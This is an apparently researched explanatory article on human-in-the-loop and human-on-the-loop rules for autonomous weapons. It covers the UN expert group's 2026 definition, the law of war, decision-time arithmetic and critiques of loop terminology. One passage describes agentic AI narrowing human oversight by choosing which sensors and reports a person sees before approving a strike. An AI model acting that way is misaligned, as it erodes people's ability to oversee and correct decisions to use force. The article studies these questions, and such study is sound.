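# Human-in-the-loop rules for military AI and the prospects of agreeing them in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons

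## Background: autonomous weapons, the law of war and the UN expert group

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. To engage a target is to use force against it, and an engagement is a single use of force against one target or a defined group of targets. United Nations documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which diplomats shorten to LAWS, while newspapers tend to call them "killer robots". States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and since 2017 in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties to the treaty.

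One way to govern such weapons would be a human-in-the-loop rule, under which no system may attack a target until a person has approved that attack. A looser "human-on-the-loop" rule lets the system attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The stricter rule raises the questions of what it would require in practice of the people and machines that carry out an attack, and whether the GGE can agree on it, given that any single state there can block a decision.

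### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps in different ways, but six steps are enough for most purposes. A drone unit hunting enemy tanks in a valley can serve as an example.

| Step | In the example | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up something warm moving along a road | Radar, heat and sound sensors do this all day with nobody watching |
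| Identify | The warm object turns out to be a tank, and an enemy one | Software can match a shape to a stored class; working out whose tank it is, or whether the crew is surrendering, is much harder |
| Select | Of four tanks, the third becomes the one to hit | Software can rank targets by a rule, such as nearest first |
| Decide | Someone judges that hitting this tank, here and now, is lawful and worth doing | Software can check conditions that people fixed in advance, such as an area and a time limit |
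| Engage | The munition dives on the tank | A machine can release a weapon and guide it |
| Assess | The unit checks whether the tank is out of action and who else was hurt | Software can compare pictures from before and after, though smoke and rubble hide a good deal |

A machine can therefore perform some version of every step, but that alone does not make a weapon autonomous. A ground radar detects objects without human help but harms nobody. An anti-tank missile may steer itself for the last kilometre towards a tank that a gunner chose.

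An autonomous weapon identifies and engages targets without a separate human decision about each one. The last human decision is to launch the weapon, minutes or hours earlier, based on what the commander knew then. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users therefore probably will not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A human-in-the-loop rule would restore a human decision between selecting a target and engaging it.

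### Where the definition draws the line

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a working definition that covers any combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result and without intervention by an operator. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, already had the same three functions, so that part of the definition was fairly stable and the late changes were to the wording around it.

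The scope of the definition depends heavily on the word "capable". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, explained the word shortly before adoption. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, he told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed or its main function. The Group had considered wording about purpose and had not adopted it. On that reading, a missile launcher with a manual and an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even while its crew operates it manually. Because the definition does not distinguish between the launcher's two modes, a human-in-the-loop rule would have to govern how armed forces use the weapon.

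In den Bosch also addressed the choice of targets. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets, and by implication a weapon sent against that formation falls outside the definition. If they have named only a class, such as any tank in the valley, and the system works out which objects belong to it and which of them to hit, the weapon falls inside it.

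Unlike autonomous weapons, decision-support systems propose or rank targets or actions but do not themselves release a weapon. One might sift drone video and intercepted calls and give an analyst forty addresses in order of priority. A person then decides whether to strike, and an ordinary aircraft with ordinary bombs may carry out the attack. The software has done most of the detecting, identifying and selecting, and it may strongly influence the decision.

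In a network, it is harder to say where a weapon system ends. Sari pointed out on EJIL:Talk! that data from one sensor may pass to an analytical program whose output feeds a weapon, and that the node that finds, confirms or attacks a target may change with the circumstances. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That left out a military weather station whose reports help a missile battery that could fire without them. Under the adopted text, the parts need only operate together. Although In den Bosch assured the Group that the meaning was the same, Sari was not convinced. The doubt seems justified, because a program that only suggests targets becomes part of such a combination once somebody connects it to a launcher and removes the approval step. States may also have to carry out the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons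 on equipment that is not itself a weapon.

### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to every side, whoever started the war. The GGE accepted in its first report, in 2017, that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a chronology by Digital Watch, a Geneva-based observatory of digital policy. States have since argued mostly about whether the existing law is enough.

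Three rules of the law of war come up constantly in the debate. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully.

Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. For example, a crew may fire on a tank but not on a civilian bus behind it.

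The rule of *proportionality* prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying a block of flats full of families to kill one sentry on the roof would break this rule. Lawfulness depends on what the attacker expected at the time of the attack, so a strike that turns out worse was not necessarily unlawful.

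The rule of *precautions in attack* requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules. For example, if an ammunition store stands next to a school and the attack can wait, the commander should strike at night, when the school is empty.

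Some of these rules are harder for a machine to follow than others. Distinction partly requires sorting objects into classes, which software can do, at least when the objects look different and nobody is trying to deceive it. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and there is no agreed unit for measuring either. The duty to call off an attack can be met only if a person or machine can still notice a change in circumstances after the weapon is launched.

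Some states, including Turkey, the United States and Israel, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Most governments and lawyers regard the core of the three rules as customary law too, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. The exact scope of the customary rules is less settled, and that uncertainty comes up in the Geneva talks whenever a draft contains the word "must".

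### How the Convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework treaty. The main text deals with matters such as scope, joining and amendment, while the rules on weapons sit in separate protocols. There are five:

- fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- mines and booby-traps
- incendiary weapons
- blinding lasers
- explosive remnants of war

A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. The parties to the protocol on explosive remnants and to the amended protocol on mines even hold their own yearly conferences, which the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) scheduled for 12 and 13 November 2026. ("High Contracting Parties" is the treaty's term for its member states.)

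All the parties meet once a year, and about every five years they hold a larger review conference, which can take up proposals for new protocols. The fifth was in 2016. The sixth ran from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), and the seventh took place in November 2026. The parties give the GGE a mandate, which sets what it may do and for how long, and it reports back to them. It cannot make law or extend its own mandate. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may attend its sessions, but only the parties make decisions.

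The parties take those decisions by consensus. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that they needed full consensus for any decision at the 2026 conference. The Group's 2023 mandate also required it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Consensus here means that there is no vote and no party present formally objects, so one party can block a decision however many others support it.

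Under consensus, a state can let a text through without fully agreeing with it and put its own reading on record. Turkey did this on the last evening of the GGE's 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and added that the Group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument. Outsiders may easily mistake a text that "passed by consensus" for a stronger commitment than it is.

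The rule also applies to procedure, where a single objection can take up days. In September 2025 three regional groups of states each reported that they had no candidate to chair that year's meeting of the parties. One of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, then put forward a Ugandan ambassador on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and have no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. At the 2026 review conference, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

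A new protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore be adopted only if no party blocked it, and each state could then decide whether to accept it. Even though it could stay out of the protocol, a government that wants to avoid limits on its conduct has some reason to block adoption. Other states can judge its conduct against a text adopted by consensus, and in time the text may count as evidence of customary law.

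### The expert group's course

The main dates are these:

- **2014 to 2016:** The parties held three informal meetings of experts, one a year, on a mandate agreed in 2013.
- **December 2016:** The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE.
- **13 to 17 November 2017:** The Group held its first session.
- **November 2023:** The parties gave the Group a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
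- **4 September 2026:** The Group adopted its report, with those elements, by consensus.
- **21 November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference gave the Group two more years to elaborate an instrument and left its legal status open.

The term "instrument" is deliberately broad and can mean a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. According to Digital Watch, the Group's 2018 report listed four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how people and machines interact and how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The 2023 mandate did not choose among them. It referred the Group to the existing protocols as an example, and also to "other options". "Elements" are agreed paragraphs that a later negotiation could turn into treaty articles or leave as they are.

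That vagueness let states that want a ban and states that want no new law work on one text for three years. The parties had hoped for a result before the end of 2025. The Group needed until the last day of its last session in 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones, as in den Bosch told the review conference's preparatory committee a few days later (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, transcript). Its report recommended that the review conference consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus what the Group should do next.

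## What human-in-the-loop control requires and how on-the-loop supervision differs

The Group's working definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator intervenes, and people usually describe the operator's possible roles in terms of a "loop". The word comes from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. A thermostat completes the cycle by itself, while someone adjusting a shower tap is part of it. In *The End of the Loop*, a critique of this vocabulary, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) says that M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA.

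*Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, divided robotic weapons into three classes. In-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input. *Losing Humanity* also counted on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" if their operators had so little chance to supervise that the weapons were effectively out of the loop.

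In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) based the distinction on whether the machine stops. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person. With a human on the loop, it carries on while the person watches. They also insisted that calling a machine autonomous means little without naming the task it does by itself, since a landmine and a toaster both run without a human once somebody has set them. For weapons, they chose the task of selecting and engaging specific targets. They therefore classed a homing torpedo as in-the-loop even though it steers itself, because a submarine crew has chosen the ship.

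The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, does not use the word "loop". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 version called such weapons "human-supervised". The 2023 revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, though the directive still defines an operator as a person.

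Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is loose partly because the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, so an American official and a campaigner may use "autonomous" for different sets of weapons. It is also loose because the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons uses the word "intended", so a weapon can qualify because of how its crew plans to use it. The GGE's chair, by contrast, read "capable" in the Group's definition as making such plans irrelevant. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and world leaders often cite it as if it did, as Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

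### When the person does nothing

The easiest way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person stays silent, looks away or loses contact.

| Situation | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| The person gives no answer | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| The person is busy with another target | The attack waits, and the target may escape or strike first | The attack goes ahead unexamined |
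| Jamming cuts the link before the decision | No attack | The attack goes ahead, unless the designers made the weapon stop when it loses contact |
| Jamming cuts the link after approval or launch | The weapon may continue to the approved target, and nobody can call it off | The weapon may go on choosing targets, and nobody can stop it |

A weapon with a person in the loop fires only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop fires unless that person stops it. If the officer who approves each shot of a ship's gun faints, an incoming missile gets through. If the officer supervising an automatic gun faints, the gun still stops the missile, but it also fires at anything else that fits its settings, which might include a friendly helicopter.

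Whether it is worse to fire wrongly or fail to fire depends on the job. Failing to fire a ship's last defence can cost many lives, whereas a drone hunting vehicles near a town can usually let one go. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had supervised autonomous defences or were developing them. Armed forces had used them narrowly, to protect occupied bases and vehicles by firing at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people. These defences were autonomous because nobody could approve each shot quickly enough to defend effectively.

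The power to veto an attack also protects less than a requirement to approve it. Scharre and Horowitz conceded that a supervisor may act too late to prevent the first wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent later ones. The Pentagon's phrase "unacceptable levels of damage" likewise implies that some damage may occur before the supervisor intervenes. The operator of the American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to override it, according to the military writer P. W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quoted. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins doubted that anyone in that position could pause, reflect and stop the machine as Stanislav Petrov did. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

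Designers must decide in advance what a supervised weapon does if jamming cuts its radio link. An enemy can defeat a drone that breaks off by using a jammer, but a drone that carries on becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon just when something has clearly gone wrong. The supervised defences in Scharre and Horowitz's survey largely avoid this dilemma because their controllers are on the same ship or base and can physically switch them off, whereas the controller of a drone a hundred kilometres away can intervene only by radio.

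Losing the link after a person has approved an attack is a milder problem. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight path after losing the signal, and they used onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. The operators might therefore have been unable to cancel an attack they had approved. A rule that required a working link until impact would ban many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. A more realistic rule would require the link until approval, and a way to abort afterwards where the weapon allows one.

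The two arrangements differ mainly in their default, so the same machine can often run either way. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. An inspector examining the drone on the ground might not be able to tell which arrangement its users had chosen.

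### What a real approval needs

A rule that required only a button press would be easy to meet and would achieve very little. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates in Geneva, wrote that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. For an approval to be a decision, the person needs time, competence, information about the target, the authority to refuse and a working communications link, and somebody has to keep a record.

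Experts disagree about how much information is enough. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign on the issue, proposed a strict standard in 2014: a commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range would not meet it, because the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. But Horowitz and Scharre thought that such a pilot has meaningful control (*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, 2015).

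Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that people will soon have neither the time nor the mental capacity to assess the data independently of the machine. DiNapoli replied that a conductor need not play every instrument. The reply is only partly convincing, because a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an operator who sees only a red box marked "tank" cannot tell whether the label is wrong. The display therefore has to include evidence besides the label, such as the image itself, along with what is known about civilians nearby.

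The person then needs time to use the information. The robot arms control committee wanted enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental harm. Such deliberation takes much longer than recognising a shape.

Competence means knowing where the weapon tends to fail, for example that its software confuses tractors with rocket launchers when there is snow on the ground. It does not require reading the code. DiNapoli compares the operator to a mortar crew, who do not need to know Newtonian physics as long as the mortar's designers understood how it worked. An operator who does not know the weapon's weaknesses has little protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

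The authority to refuse gets less attention. None of the four definitions of meaningful human control that DiNapoli collected mentions it explicitly, though permission means little if the person cannot withhold it. Formal authority may not be enough, because an operator who has to justify refusals to a superior, but not approvals, will probably refuse less often than the evidence warrants.

The link has to carry the picture to the operator and the answer back to the weapon quickly. With a three-second delay, a lorry moving at 60 kilometres an hour is 50 metres from where the operator sees it.

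The record should contain what the person saw, what they decided and how long they took. An investigator would learn more from a log showing 400 approvals, at two seconds each and with no refusals, than from a training manual.

A supervisor on the loop needs all of this too. Unlike an approver, who is asked to decide on each engagement, the supervisor must notice without a prompt that one among many is wrong.

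### One target, a group or a whole mission

The requirement that a person approve "an attack" is imprecise because an attack can be almost any size. In the simplest case the approval covers one object, such as the third tank on the road, but it may also cover a group. The Pentagon accepts a "specific target group" in place of a single target, and gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, a "particular formation of enemy tanks" and a particular flotilla. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. In den Bosch made much the same distinction for the GGE.

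A commander might even approve a whole mission at once, for example by telling a drone to search a district all afternoon and destroy any radar it finds. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern looking for enemy radars. Scharre and Horowitz classify it as a weapon with a human out of the loop because the person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit. But someone who wanted to call it human-approved could argue that this person had approved everything it did.

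Just Security described a case in which even the approval of a group becomes doubtful. Reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander approved. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes before the launch alone, so the formation may be spread over more than 300 square kilometres, perhaps among tanks from other units. The drones would in practice be searching an area for a type of vehicle, and the Pentagon's text does not specify how tightly bound a group must be.

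Some missiles present the problem on a smaller scale. A pilot may fire a missile that has no data on a particular aircraft and switches on its seeker only when it reaches a point in the sky. It then searches for anything that fits its settings. The crew's tactics have to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view at that moment, so the approval holds only as long as no other aircraft enters it.

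In *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016), the British campaign group Article 36 warned that governments might interpret "an attack" more and more broadly, until human legal judgement was too diluted to mean anything. The group therefore called for that judgement at the most basic tactical level of fighting, rather than at the level of an operation or a strategy.

To put that into a rule, negotiators would have to settle what besides target type identifies a group, how many targets one approval may cover, over what area and for how long. "These six tanks, within two kilometres of the bridge, for the next ten minutes" would be a workable approval. It would lapse once the tanks scattered, and the swarm would then need a new approval, which it could get only if its radio still worked. Armed forces facing heavy jamming will not like that condition, which is likely to be among the hardest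 to negotiate.

### The arithmetic of deciding in time

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and the crew must engage it before it comes within 5 kilometres. The crew has 67 seconds if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 22 seconds if it flies at 900 metres a second.

The officer can use only part of this time to think. If the radar and software need eight seconds to establish what they are tracking, and carrying out the decision takes another two, the officer has 57 seconds to decide about the slow missile and 12 about the fast one. Someone with a clear display and good training might make a sensible decision in 12 seconds about an object that is obviously a missile, but this would be harder with a doubtful object, such as an aircraft that does not answer its radio.

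An officer on the loop has at most the same 12 seconds to veto the shot, and fewer if the system fires as soon as it is ready. If the officer does nothing in that time, the system fires, whereas an in-the-loop system would hold its fire. The designers could make the on-the-loop system wait until the last moment, which would give the officer the most time to decide but would give up the chance of a second shot.

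Earlier detection helps: if an airborne radar finds the fast missile at 50 kilometres, the window grows from 22 seconds to 50. The captain could also authorise fire in advance, for ten minutes, at anything that comes from the north faster than 250 metres a second. But that approval covers a class of objects, most of which nobody has seen yet, so it would be more accurate to call it supervised autonomy with a time limit.

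When many targets arrive at once, there may be too few operators to check them. Suppose thirty drones reach a base within 120 seconds and an operator needs 20 seconds to assess each one properly. The assessments take 600 seconds in total, so the base needs at least five operators, each handling six drones without a pause. Even that assumes the drones arrive evenly spaced and none needs a second look. If ten arrive in the first 20 seconds, five operators can assess only half of them in that time. Sixty drones would require ten operators, and an attacker can probably add drones faster than a defender can train operators.

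At 20 seconds per drone, one supervisor with a veto can examine only six of the thirty. This arrangement seems to save four salaries, but the other 24 engagements go ahead without anyone having looked at them. Dividing the time evenly would give each drone four seconds. If three of the thirty are friendly drones on their way home and the supervisor picks six at random, there is about an even chance that none of the three is examined.

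Defenders of supervision can best reply that the cases a person reviews need not be chosen at random. Software could pass the doubtful cases to the supervisor and handle the plain ones itself. If it estimates its own uncertainty well, one supervisor can cover many cases. This would not catch the mistakes the software makes with high confidence, because those would be among the 24 cases the supervisor does not review.

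A single operator could also treat the thirty drones as one raid, check that nothing friendly is in the air and approve the engagements together. This may well count as real approval if the raid is clearly separate from everything else in the sky. The operator would need good knowledge of the whole airspace rather than of each drone, and the approach would not work over a city where police and delivery drones were also flying.

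### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement

Many states and campaigners would rather regulate the quality of control than require an approval before each attack. Their usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which Article 36 first used in a 2013 report on British policy, according to Horowitz and Scharre. Roff and Moyes set out its two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and merely pressing a button is not control. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out such token involvement, though Article 36 has itself called the phrase a placeholder.

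The group has proposed four elements to fill it:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

This is wider than a human-in-the-loop rule because it also covers how engineers build the weapon. It is also looser in one respect, because a human must be able to intervene but need not approve each attack. A well-understood defensive gun with an alert supervisor could arguably meet all four elements while firing on its own.

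Horowitz and Scharre's own version is even looser. They asked for informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, enough information to ensure that its use is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. They did not require the ability to intervene after launch, so ordinary homing missiles meet their standard.

They also found that supporters of the phrase disagreed about its legal purpose. Some see it as a way of designing and using weapons so that commanders can comply with existing law. Others see it as a separate rule that could make a weapon unlawful even if it satisfied distinction, proportionality and every other requirement. A government might readily accept the first reading and oppose the second, and if a text contained only the phrase, readers could not tell which reading the government had accepted.

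In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the idea more precise by proposing two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

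Suppose a commander wants to spare hospitals but uses a radar-attacking drone that cannot tell when a radar stands on a hospital roof. The drone fails the tracking condition because neither the commander's reason nor the hospital's presence affects what it does. Having a person approve each strike would help only if that person could see the roof. By contrast, an automatic gun that fires only at objects falling on the base along a rocket's path might pass both conditions without anyone approving a shot, as long as an officer is accountable for switching it on. On this account, approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. The account leaves open, among other things, which moral reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them.

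The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2023), called this wording a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and noted that the Pentagon had kept it when revising its directive. A commander can exercise judgement without keeping control, for example by studying a map, seeing that only military radars stand in a valley and launching a Harpy into it. The commander has no control over the weapon once it is searching. According to DiNapoli, American officials have at times taken "control" to mean something close to manual operation, which would explain some of their resistance.

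"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgement varies with the setting. This makes some sense, since a ship under missile attack is very different from a drone over a town. But there is no agreed way to show that a level was inappropriate. The GGE's 2025 drafts combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves the same question open.

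Horowitz and Scharre worried that "meaningful" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, and so could "appropriate". Charles Trumbull, a law professor whom DiNapoli quotes, was less worried because the law of war already contains loose standards, such as "all feasible precautions", and states give them meaning through practice. He may be right in the long run, but for now most of the relevant practice is secret, and each government would judge its own weapons.

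### The objection to loop language

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop to evaluate AI. One objection is that nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, is in the loop if the task is driving the car, and on the loop if the task is managing the gap. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) made the same point about the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The human is out of the loop when the missile calculates its course, but in the loop if the pilot's decision to fire is counted.

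Human control is harder to classify when a person directs a machine without operating it directly. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside fighter pilots, and a former Air Force secretary compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. It is unclear whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, regarded a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

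DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does. Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues listed nine roles for humans in automated decisions, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" kept on to preserve a job. A person in any of these roles counts as a human in the loop, and so does an operator who is present but not paying attention.

The complaint also concerns design. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigators blamed the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Steering control had moved from one station to another without the crew intending it, and they became confused about who was steering. The accident happened even though many people were in the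 loop. A rule that covers only the person who presses the button would not address failures like this, and might help put the blame on whoever was at the controls.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, can erode the integrity of the decision loop as these systems move from analysing information to directing action. By the time a person sees a proposed strike, the software may have chosen which sensors to consult, which reports to leave out and which options to offer.

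DiNapoli instead calls control meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system produces. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. On that view, a thoroughly tested C-RAM can be under meaningful control even in its fully automatic mode, because it applies the judgement of the engineers who programmed it. The ICRC has questioned whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks targets. Its doubt is reasonable, because the engineers decided what a rocket looks like on radar but could not know what would be flying over a particular base on a given night.

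The criticism is strong when "the loop" is only a loose description, but much weaker against a carefully drafted rule. Negotiators can define the loop as the decision to use force against an identified target or group, and can set conditions that make approval more than a button press. They can also add duties on testing and interface design while still requiring approval. If they adopted DiNapoli's standard instead, a government could answer any complaint by pointing to its test programme, most of which it would keep secret. Under an approval rule, it would have to name the person who approved the attack and show what that person saw.

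## Legal and moral arguments: does the law already require a person to decide?

If the law of war already required a person to approve each engagement, a treaty would only need to write that duty down, and governments that oppose new law would have little reason to object. If it does not, a human-in-the-loop rule is a new restriction, and its supporters have to defend it on moral or practical grounds.

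The legal argument is mostly about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. Its most detailed duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), the ICRC lawyer Jean-François Quéguiner explained that these people need not have first-hand knowledge of the target and usually rely on intelligence from others. But a commander may launch an attack only once all the available information has convinced him or her that the target is military. If time passes between the plan and the attack, somebody has to update the information.

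The ICRC built on this wording in its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It argued that the law can work only through human decisions, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. Machines may carry out technical tasks, such as measuring a radar signal, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. The ICRC added that a person always decides to launch the weapon, whatever its makers say about machines "deciding". This makes it harder to derive an approval rule from Article 57, because every autonomous weapon now in use already has someone who decided to launch it.

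Proportionality seems to be the rule that most clearly calls for human judgement. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian has pointed out that the law's terms are vague by design. They leave a commander room for judgement, much as sentencing rules do for a judge, and they let others contest the decision afterwards. A program that needs precisely labelled examples has few to learn from, because nobody can label an attack "excessive" with that precision.

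Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, quotes Venkatasubramanian in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) but draws a different conclusion. Jensen reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis but not requiring a human to do it. He argues that if a machine could one day do the analysis better, the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the best "humanly possible".

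The drafting history does not settle the matter, because the delegates who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s were not choosing between people and machines. When they argued about the words "plan or decide", they were worried about rank. The Swiss thought the phrase might burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations agreed. Most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The delegates evidently did not mean to place the duty only on whoever releases the weapon.

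Jensen goes further than the American government. The United States wrote in a 2019 working paper for the GGE, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, that the rules on attacks "do not impose duties on machines". The ICRC and the United States therefore agree that people bear the duties, but they disagree about what those people must know and when.

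### When an attack begins

The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it operates, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC compares this to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

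The United States had already argued, in its 2019 paper, that activating a weapon might not be an "attack" at all, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Suppose a commander releases a weapon that may hit up to twenty vehicles in an afternoon. By the ICRC's reading, that is up to twenty attacks, and the commander must judge the proportionality of each before launch. By the American reading, the commander could weigh the overall risk to civilians against the overall advantage, so the total could be judged proportionate even if one strike was badly disproportionate. The ICRC allows a user to consider the combined advantage only when the strikes belong together, for example when they destroy an air-defence network radar by radar.

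Neither reading requires anyone to approve individual strikes. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) likewise describes growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment, but much less agreement about what that judgement must involve.

Article 57 supports supervision more strongly, because it imposes a duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A paper on precautions from a Sanremo round table (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021) describes this as a continuing duty that usually lasts until the attack begins and sometimes continues during it. The duty binds those who have both the authority and the practical ability to act. The ICRC infers that a user must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time.

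The usual reply, which Horowitz and Scharre made, is that a thrown rock cannot be called back. The law has never banned projectiles for that reason. But a drone, unlike a rock, may search for hours while circumstances change. The ICRC also argues that a commander cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse failing to take a precaution if another available weapon would have let someone intervene.

### Weapons that states already accept

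In automatic mode, naval close-in guns fire without anyone's approval. If the law required a person to approve every attack, navies would break it whenever they used that mode. This would be true even when the guns were used defensively, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC does not claim that navies are breaking the law in this way. It counts the guns as autonomous weapons and treats their supervised use as an example of armed forces setting limits that help them comply with the law.

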